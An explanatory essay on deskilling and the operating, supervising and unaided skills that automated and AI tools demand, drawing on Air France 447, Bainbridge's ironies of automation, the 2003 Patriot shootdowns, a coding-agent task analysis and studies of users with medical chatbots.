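# Deskilling and the operator skill that complex automated and AI tools require

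## What deskilling is and why automation can demand more skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. It is a standing worry in the study of automation because few automated tools run entirely by themselves. An operator directs them, watches over them and steps in when they fail, and may need skills that the tool gives little chance to practise. Engineers and psychologists first described the problem in process plants and airliner cockpits, and it now arises with AI tools in offices, customer support and programming. The word also covers jobs that employers have redesigned to need less skill, and people often apply it to learners who never acquired a skill.

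### Air France flight 447

On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. Shortly after 2:10 UTC, high over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the small tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested.

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's civil aviation safety investigators, reconstructs what followed. The crew had a known procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to steady the aircraft's pitch and thrust. The displays showed wrong speeds for about a minute at most. But the pilot flying pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and within a minute it had lost so much speed that it was leaving the conditions in which it could fly. It stalled, meaning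 the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. At 2:14 the aircraft hit the sea, and nobody survived.

The copilots had never trained in flight at high altitude to fly by hand or to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at around 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. In service the autopilot flew the cruise, and BEA concluded that training did not make up for the missing manual practice. So the skill they lacked was probably one they had never learned on the job.

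The stall warning made things worse. It cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the warning as spurious, so it is hard to blame the accident on two unusually weak pilots.

French courts have disagreed about who is responsible for that gap. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. The judges faulted Air France over pilot training and found that the crew had not been sufficiently prepared for such a complex failure. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter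 over 2009*.

### Operating, supervising and unaided skill

Operating skill is the ability to get good results from a tool. Supervising skill is the ability to notice that the tool is wrong and to correct, stop or replace it in time. Unaided skill is the ability to do the work, or check it, without the tool. Employers easily take operating skill as proof of the other two, because it is the only one they see on an ordinary day.

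Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, retell a case of deskilling among accountants that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues documented in 2023. A company that relied on an accounting package with sophisticated automation replaced it with a less automated one. Its accountants had been able to operate the old package, but the company then found that they had lost the skill to carry out one of their own accounting processes without it, and disruption followed.

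Others in the same office could have different combinations of these skills. A new recruit who learned the process on paper could do it by hand but not know how to set up the software. A colleague who can do both might still approve a wrong figure every month, because supervising also requires knowing where this particular package goes wrong and routinely checking there. A senior reviewer might notice an implausible balance and stop the entry without being able to redo the calculation, which is good enough as long as someone else in the office can.

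### What people mean by deskilling

The older meaning of deskilling concerns jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman claimed that managers break craft work into simple steps, keep the planning for themselves and leave workers with routines that cheaper labour can perform. In this sense, deskilling reduces the skill a job requires, regardless of who holds it. If a factory moves a machinist to loading and unloading a programmed lathe, the machinist immediately has a deskilled job, despite still having the skills of the craft.

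Crowston and Bolici mostly use "deskilling" to mean that the work left for people requires less skill than the original job did. They apply the term to a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,179 customer support agents with an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% overall and by 34% among novice and low-skilled agents, while the most skilled gained very little. Crowston and Bolici interpret this as deskilling because an agent no longer needs as much skill to perform well. That is a fair reading of what the job now requires, but the figures are not evidence that any agent got worse at the work, and they are consistent with novices having learned something from the assistant's suggestions.

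The claim that individuals have lost a skill is separate and needs its own evidence that the same people, when tested without the tool, do worse than they once did. Never forming a skill is also different from losing one. A trainee whose tool does the exercises has no earlier skill level to use as a baseline, so researchers have to compare that trainee with others who learned without the tool.

Employers can also redesign a job so that it needs more skill. Crowston and Bolici cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 account of a paper mill where automation gave production workers control over more than the single functions they had handled before, along with some of their managers' work. The different senses of deskilling also don't have to occur together. Cruising in an A330 requires less of a pilot, minute by minute, than flying by hand would, but when the autopilot disconnects, the pilot may have to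 do something they have never done.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why this happens. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep quantities such as temperature and flow on target.

Her argument starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the rest to the operator. The result can be an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody chose with people's strengths in mind, and the designer may have provided little support for them. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong, or calls someone more experienced, who may be just as out of practice.

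Bainbridge's first point is that operators who only monitor an automated plant can lose the skill they need to take over. Experienced operators can move a plant from one setting to another with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly to its new level. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills like this fade without use, especially the sense of how large a correction to make and when. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner, and have trouble telling whether an odd response means a fault in the plant or a misjudged correction. When someone has to take over, something is probably already wrong, so the job calls for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average.

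The knowledge needed for diagnosis decays in a similar way. People quickly retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that experience. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for this. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once knows much less about the current state of the process.

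Watching an automated process is harder than it sounds. Vigilance experiments, for which Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 work, show that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it is broken. Making operators keep a log is a traditional way to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

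A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, but then has an operator monitor it to confirm that those decisions are right. The operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge argues that if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, the operator has been given an impossible task.

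She therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems, those that least often need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice during their normal work, but operators who are hardly ever needed must get all their practice elsewhere. A manager would naturally budget less for training in such a plant.

A company can also go a long time without noticing the loss of skill. The first people to monitor an automated plant are often the ones who used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. If that is right, an automated system's early record makes it look better than it is, because the results depend partly on skills that operators gained from years of manual work the system has since replaced.

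Bainbridge based her argument mostly on what psychologists knew about memory, attention and manual control. She did not measure operators before and after automation, and she hedged both of her best-known conclusions. Direct evidence for the argument has to come from later studies of skill loss and of learners.

She also argued that human skill matters most when somebody must keep a process going while working out what is wrong, as with an aircraft in the air. If shutting down is simple and cheap, an automatic shutdown is the straightforward solution. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, no operator can help, so the automatic response has to be reliable. Office software is easy to switch off, but that doesn't solve the problem if the work still has to be done, as the accountants' employer found when it switched its software off.

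### Faults that look like lost skill

Operators also fail for other reasons, and more practice at the task will not fix all of them. Complacency, in this literature, means checking a tool too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following a tool's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Operators can also lack situation awareness, which is knowing what the system is doing now, why, and what it will do next. Bainbridge's operators were building this awareness when they came in early.

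*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, finds that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, in teams as well as individually, and the review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If this strong claim holds, organisations that rely mainly on reminders to check the output are not adequately protected against automation bias.

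Studies draw the line between automation bias and complacency differently. The 2010 review classes errors of omission, where the operator fails to act, as automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, examines the first failure after a run of correct performance. It holds that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency. Anyone comparing rates across studies has to check which errors each one counted.

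Several of these faults seem to have occurred together on flight 447. The pilot flying probably deferred to a tool by trying to follow the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the display that indicate what attitude to fly. The bars had vanished and come back several times, and BEA thinks they may have prompted him to keep the nose up. The other copilot was anxiously calling the captain back, which may have caused a lapse of attention that left him less able to take in the stall warning. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, to a rapid descent, intermittent alarms and two colleagues who could not explain what had happened. However well he could fly, he had no situation awareness and very little time to build any.

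Practice in hand-flying at altitude would have helped with handling the plane in the first minute. It would have helped the captain much less, because he needed more time or clearer information. BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall directly. It also questioned whether the crossbars should be designed to reappear automatically after they disappear.

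A manager investigating a missed error can often separate these causes with a few trials on similar cases. The manager first tells the operator that something is wrong and roughly where. An operator who then finds and fixes the error had the skill but had lapsed in attention. If the operator still misses it, the manager removes the tool's recommendation and asks for a fresh judgement. A better answer suggests that the operator had been deferring to the tool. The manager also allows time to study the state of the system, in case the operator hadn't understood it. An operator who still cannot do the work lacks the skill and needs practice, either as a refresher if they once had the skill or as teaching from the beginning if they never did.

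## Working out which skills a tool demands

A manager who runs trials like these learns which skills an operator lacked only after something has gone wrong. Before introducing the tool, an employer can identify many of these skills by working through the job in four steps.

Working out which skills a tool demands starts with a list of the functions it takes over, written as actions. A payroll package, for instance, works out each person's pay, deducts the tax and sends the payments to the bank. "Deducts the tax" is a more useful entry than "payroll automation" because someone can ask what has to be right beforehand and what happens if the deduction is wrong.

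The next step is to list the tasks that the payroll package leaves to people. Some are daily, such as entering new staff and correcting hours. Somebody also has to judge whether the package's figures are believable. People must also handle events that may not happen in a normal year, such as a tax rule changing mid-month, the bank connection failing on payday, or the package paying everyone twice. Watching the payroll office for a week would probably reveal none of these events, so the employer has to learn about them from incident records, the supplier's list of known faults, and people who used to run the payroll by hand.

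For each item left to people, an analyst should record what a person must know and how quickly they must act. A clerk who notices a double payment needs to know that the bank can cancel a batch and whom to call, and may have less than an hour to act. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe how to do this for soldiers in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, where they call it job and task analysis. The analyst breaks each piece of work into activities, including mental ones, until reaching skills the trainees already have. Training then has to cover the skills they lack. Hawley and his colleagues warn against just updating an old task list when people have started using a system for something new, a shortcut that is tempting because a proper analysis is slow and expensive.

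They also point out that a trainee can meet the standard for every separate task and still struggle to do the whole job. So it helps to write the rare events as complete situations ("everyone has been paid twice and it is 3 p.m.") and ask a clerk to talk through them. Sometimes this shows that nobody could act fast enough. Training won't fix that, so the employer needs a safeguard in the tool or a slower process.

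The final step is to count the people who can do each item now, by name and by shift, and to find out how long it takes to train another person to do it alone, which may be much longer than the course. That time can then be compared with how long people usually stay in the post.

### Automating the easy parts and the hard parts

Which tasks a tool automates determines whether the remaining work needs less skill, according to David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025). They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that one worker has to perform together. In their model, a worker can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it.

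Suppose a job has three tasks, with difficulties of 2, 3 and 8 out of 10. The average is a little over 4, but only someone at level 8 can hold the job. If a machine takes over the two easy tasks, the average difficulty rises to 8. The job still requires level 8, but the worker now spends the whole day on the hardest task. If the machine takes over the hard task instead, the average falls to 2.5 and anyone at level 3 can do the job. The change in the first case may be bigger in a real office, where a less skilled worker could once have done the easy tasks and left the hard one to a colleague.

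Accounting clerks are their example of a job that lost its easy parts. Computers took over basic bookkeeping, and the clerks kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their job. Computers took over the more expert work, such as pricing and checking stock against specifications, and left counting, weighing and stocking shelves. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Thompson gave MIT Sloan a similar but more familiar example: satellite navigation automated taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

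The pattern holds across 303 occupations, where losing relatively inexpert tasks went with higher pay and fewer workers, and losing expert tasks went with lower pay and more workers. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs could also have declined because productivity grew faster than demand for the work. They rate a task as more expert if its official description uses rare words that belong to a particular field. This measure predicts wages well, but it could easily miss some supervising skills. For example, "Watch the display and stop the process if something looks wrong" may describe the hardest thing an operator has to do, yet it contains no specialist words.

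People still need expertise in an automated task if they must check the machine's work or take over from it. The model assumes that nobody needs this expertise once a machine does the task, which is a more important limit for anyone staffing an automated system. The assumption is roughly true of a taxi driver with a reliable map. But where people must check or take over, the task remains part of their job in a different form, and an employer who leaves it out will hire and train for the wrong job.

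Recent data on AI do not suggest that people can do without the skills AI is good at. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) tracks occupations from 2011 to 2025 using O*NET, a US database of job requirements based on surveys of workers. For each occupation, O*NET rates roughly 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge by how much they matter and how proficient a worker must be. The paper matches these to 383 AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and uses the models' scores to measure how exposed each capability is to AI. Deductive reasoning was the most exposed, along with reading and listening comprehension.

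Within occupations, required proficiency rose more for the more exposed capabilities. But total requirements fell in the occupations most exposed overall, which Cantarella and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of the range of capabilities that people need. On this reading, an accountant's job might demand better reasoning than before but less of many other capabilities.

These are associations, and some rest on unreliable measurements. The benchmark scores cover only 2023 to 2025, so much of the change in job requirements may predate today's AI models. A second measure, based on how much researchers and the media published about AI in each area, ranked physical stamina as the most exposed capability, and the two measures agreed only weakly at that level of detail. A falling total could also mean slightly lower requirements across all capabilities, without any narrowing. Still, these findings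 give employers no grounds for hiring people who reason less well because an AI model reasons well.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system made up of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets. Nine were enemy ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. The fullest account of how this happened is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns.

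In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where many more objects could be mistaken for a target, and the Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step of an interception, so the Army used automatic mode against them and gained great confidence in it. It then reduced the experience level and training of Patriot crews.

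By 2003 Patriot detected and classified objects and could launch at them. The crew had to use what they knew from outside the system to judge whether the classification made sense, and stop a wrong launch in time. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed a unit to fire at one in self-defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an earlier review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts the time available for that decision at less than 10 seconds.

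After this, commanders had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire before someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. To prepare for an engagement, the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under his command were still in automatic mode, so taking the launchers off standby allowed the first available one to fire. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no ballistic missile to find, hit the F/A-18.

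Hawley's team reported two main findings in 2004. The first, which they called "undisciplined automation", was that designers had automated functions, and users had adopted them, without enough thought about the effect on people's work. Operators got the tasks the system could not handle, much like the leftover tasks Bainbridge had described in 1983. Hawley writes that designers and testers gave little explicit attention to what these tasks were, whether operators could reasonably do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the machine and crew would be together. These questions, which the developers had about two decades to ask, are close to the second and third steps of the procedure above.

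The second finding was that crews misused the automation by relying on it more than its record justified. Hawley was careful about blaming them, because they did what the Army had trained them to do, in a culture that stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system without question.

The simplest alternative explanation for the shootdowns is that the machine was faulty. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Later software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the test findings did not reach crew training or operating procedures. If Patriot had classified the aircraft correctly, neither crew would have needed any special skill. But the developers had assumed that operators would make up for the known faults, and nobody tested that assumption. Crews who hadn't heard that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile had little reason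 to check for that error.

An Army board of inquiry partly blamed the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready. It recommended a formal reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that hindsight. The standby arrangement was also dangerous, because it gave an ordinary preparatory order the effect of an order to fire. And the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control stations.

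In 2006 the Army tested a new version of the software with many fixes, and simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common. The crews had not reached their training targets, so the result could reflect bad software, weak crews or both. Hawley also had a stake in the argument, because he had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But his conclusions have outside support from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and separately recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises.

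The most likely explanation is that the classifier had known faults and the crews were unprepared to doubt it. More skill would probably have helped most with the F/A-18, where someone who understood the modes could have seen what the order would do. It is less clear that better training would have saved the Tornado, because the crew had only a few seconds. Hawley became more pessimistic over the years, and by 2017 he thought it might be unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

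The board criticised the training's emphasis on rote drills and called on the Army to "re-look the level of expertise required" to operate Patriot. Hawley and colleagues then compared qualification times. A US Patriot officer could go from novice to qualified in about eight months, and an enlisted operator in about nine. More than half of the enlisted operator's 19-week course covered maintenance. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months to qualify and then had to pass regular practical exams to stay on alert duty. US air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports took 28 to 40 months to qualify.

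Two organisations with comparable work had both settled on programmes of more than two years. That roughly matches the research Hawley and colleagues cite, in which becoming an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. They do not claim to know the right length, and none of this proves that the longer programmes produced safer crews.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added more oversight to launch decisions. Crews began to train on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question a classification. Engineers added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as the standby arrangement without its drawbacks.

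The amount and style of training changed less. Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate coached practice aimed at building expertise, using soldiers from an operational unit. The results were good, and units became able to buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this work and quotes J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, as finding that Patriot still demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. As of 2017, training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

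Patriot missile crews had to recognise when the system had classified something wrongly, which required knowing a good deal about how it made classifications. The Army had thought cheaper, less experienced crews would be sufficient because the system had taken over the difficult part.

### Applying the procedure to a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that, given a written request, takes over reading the software, editing the code and testing the result. One way to start listing the tasks it leaves to people is to ask those who work with such tools.

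*Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (Alencar, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 75 software engineers who had no more than two years' experience and used large language models at work. The researchers asked open questions about the skills the engineers relied on and sorted the answers into categories. Among technical skills, 30 engineers mentioned writing prompts and supplying context, 27 checking the output, 23 debugging and 17 software architecture. Among non-technical skills, 44 mentioned critical thinking and 42 communication, which mostly meant describing a problem clearly. Writing prompts is a skill in operating the tool, but most of the others are skills that programmers needed before AI tools existed and now use to supervise them.

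A team can combine such answers with its own incident records. If its agent can change code but cannot release it without an engineer's approval, the list might look like this:

| Left to the engineer | What it requires | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the change and its limits | Knowing what users need and which parts of the system must stay as they are | Before the agent starts |
| Judge whether the design fits | Knowing how the parts of the system depend on one another | Hours, before approval |
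| Check the code and its tests | Reading unfamiliar code and spotting cases the tests leave out | Hours, often with other changes waiting |
| Catch security flaws | Knowing how attackers exploit such code and what data it can reach | Before release |
| Fix what the agent cannot | Debugging without the agent's help | Hours to days |
| Restore service after a bad release | Knowing the live system and how to return to the last working version | Minutes, possibly at night |

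The survey is a better guide to the top of this table than to the bottom. Only five engineers mentioned security and six mentioned testing. No category covered recovering from a bad release, though nine engineers mentioned infrastructure and tools, which are part of it. Engineers asked what they rely on will naturally think of an ordinary day. They were also all beginners, and only eight described exploratory or agent-style use. Hawley similarly objected to relying on questionnaires in weapons tests because operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". The team should therefore ask its most experienced engineers about rare events, and should not assume a skill is unimportant because few engineers mentioned it.

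The agent can make the job harder or easier, depending on which work the team gives it. If it takes only routine fixes, engineers will spend more of their time on difficult design and debugging, just as the accounting clerks spent more of theirs on problem-solving. If it also takes the difficult work, the job will require less skill only if the team no longer has to check or repair what the agent produces, in which case most rows of the table would no longer apply.

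The last step is to count how many people have each skill and how many the team needs. Almost everyone on the team may be able to describe a change to the agent, while only two people can restore the payment service at night. Suppose the team needs four who can, a new engineer takes a year to learn it, and engineers stay for two years. Each engineer is then available for this duty for only one year, so the team needs eight people at any time, four of them still learning. The manager can estimate the training time from how long recent recruits worked before they handled an incident alone. Recruits may not have learned much about the tools at university, since 41 of the 75 engineers reported little or no teaching about language models in their degrees, or left the question blank.

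The times in the table can also show that a task shouldn't be left to people. If the agent had permission to delete live customer data, an engineer might have only seconds to notice a wrong command and stop it. No training would make that a reasonable job. The team could withhold the permission, or have the agent wait for an engineer's consent before each deletion, as Patriot does before a launch under Weapon Safe.

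## Testing what ordinary users achieve with the tool

A list of skills like the one for the coding agent is a forecast of what users will need. To find out whether users have those skills, evaluators have to give them the tool and score what they produce. The tool alone can score far higher on written questions than its users do when working with it.

The people who write test questions do part of the user's work in advance. An exam question about a patient gives the relevant symptoms in clear language, while someone with a stomach ache has to decide what to mention, put it into words and work out which part of the reply matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap" and notes that doctors close it by taking a patient's history. It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach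 the finally accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A written test question can therefore skip the stage at which doctors make most of their diagnoses.

### Four groups to compare

A minimum test compares the tool working alone, ordinary users with the tool, and similar users with whatever they would otherwise use. Where possible, it also includes experts using the tool. Every group gets the same cases and marking scheme, and the tester randomly assigns which ordinary users get the tool.

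| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Tool alone and ordinary users with it | The usability gap, or how much of the tool's ability fails to reach the result |
| Ordinary users with and without the tool | The benefit of giving them the tool |
| Experts and ordinary users, both with the tool | How much a user's skill matters |
| Tool alone and ordinary users without it | How much users could gain if the gap were zero |

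If T is the tool's score alone, U is the users' score with the tool, and C is the score of a control group working without it, then the possible gain (T − C) equals the usability gap (T − U) plus the actual benefit (U − C). A tool can therefore perform far better than its intended users and still not help them, if the usability gap is as large as the possible gain.

The experts' scores help explain any gap between what ordinary users achieve with the tool and what it achieves alone. If the experts nearly match the tool's own score, training or more careful hiring might close the gap for other users. If they also fall well short, the cause is more likely to be the tool's design or the way people work with it. When a tool cannot do the job alone, the experts' score replaces T.

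The test should include some cases that the tool gets wrong. Otherwise a user who copies every answer gets the top mark, and the test measures skill at operating the tool but not at supervising it.

### Chatbots and medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a test with the first three of these groups and published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to deal with medical problems as if the problems had come up at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Their answer on conditions counted as correct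 if at least one of those they named was on the doctors' list.

Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, a gap of at least 60 percentage points. The control group, which worked without the models, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition and scored about 13 points higher. If the chatbot users had matched the models' own score, they would have scored about 47 points above the control group.

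The models alone were right about the course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users were right in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the users. In every group, people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The 60-point figure probably overstates the problem, because the marking scheme did not penalise wrong conditions. A model that lists several conditions has several chances to match, whereas participants named only 1.33 on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison, since everyone had to pick one, and it determines whether a sick person gets to hospital. But the models were much worse at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions, so there was less room for users to score below them.

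Each model suggested a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of its conversations. So roughly 26 of the 60 points were lost before the model suggested one, and at least another 34 were lost between that suggestion and the user's final answer.

Users caused some of the first loss by leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two other users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and most people would have no reason to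 know that this matters.

The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail, and one recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to the same user.

Users also had difficulty choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly higher. One participant relied on the model's suggestions because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another, more sensibly, held back a symptom to check the suggestions against it later.

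Participants received £2.25 to act out a written case. Real patients would know their symptoms firsthand but might also be frightened. The experiment did not include a group of doctors using the same chatbots, so it cannot show how much of the gap a skilled user would have avoided.

### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

All three models date from 2024. More medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap in naming conditions, because the models already scored about 95% on their own. A newer model might still do better by asking for missing details and making its main advice hard to overlook. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how large the gap for medical advice is today.

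Google has tested chatbots that lead the conversation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and with one trained to ask for context first. They rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to them. In a larger experiment, Tan, Thompson and colleagues analysed 866 conversations with 802 adults preparing for a doctor's appointment (*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 2026). Some used a chatbot that gathered their history, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions, while others used the same model with minimal instructions. Doctors who did not know the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of the sampled conversations with the structured chatbot and 51%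 of the others.

This is good evidence that the design of a conversation matters when the model stays the same. It doesn't measure the usability gap, because neither experiment scored whether people reached the right answer or included a group without AI. Asking questions should reduce the loss from missing information, but it's less clear whether it also helps people pick the right suggestion from several.

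In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little experience of the subject. Some could use several leading models from 2025 and others only the internet. Overall accuracy was about 17% with AI and 5% without. On a molecular biology test, however, novices using AI scored 25%, below both the models alone (49%) and experts without AI (33%). Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where the researchers had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

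Many of these novices checked the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who knows much less than the tool will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, so checking, normally a good habit, can lower their score. The novices beat the best model on one set of questions, Humanity's Last Exam, which might suggest that people add something there. However, this evidence is weaker because a few participants had found the questions online.

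AI models may be less able to help with practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 beginners for eight weeks in a laboratory. The half with AI models were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than the half with only the internet, although they tended to get further through the steps. Heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task where the researchers looked for a link.

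AI tools have also clearly helped users in some trials. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with AI chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students have learned what to look for in a case, which may be why they avoided the trouble that Bean's participants had. Neither result will necessarily carry over to an employer's own staff.

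### Skill with the tool and skill in the subject

A user may do well with a tool because they know how to operate it or because they know the subject, and researchers who recruit "experienced users" may confuse the two. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) measured them separately among 36 students in a graduate data-science course. The students came from fields as different as music and computer science, and their programming environment had Google's Gemini built in. They rated their own technical experience, experience with AI models and communication skills.

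In a timed exercise with about 15 minutes per task, technically experienced students did significantly better than novices when both worked without AI, but not when both worked with it. In four homework assignments where everyone had AI and plenty of time, however, technical experience predicted higher grades, while neither AI experience nor communication skills did.

Operating skill may still be important. The technically experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used the AI to improve their plans, while novices used it more to fix errors. The experienced students seem to have operated the tool better because they knew what a good analysis required. Self-rated AI experience probably reflects everyday use more than the ability to operate the tool well. With only 36 students, the study could also have missed a modest effect of AI experience, and the lack of a significant difference in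 the timed exercise does not prove that the two groups were equal.

The people who score highest with a tool may not gain the most from it, because experts start with high scores and have less room to improve. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with an AI model scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so medical training had not enabled the doctors who used the model to match its performance.

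A different way of working may narrow the gap between what the AI scores alone and what clinicians score with its help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed a written case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than either score with AI help. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, where treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the result was compatible with either a modest benefit or none. Few treatments failed in either group, which left little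 room for improvement on that measure.

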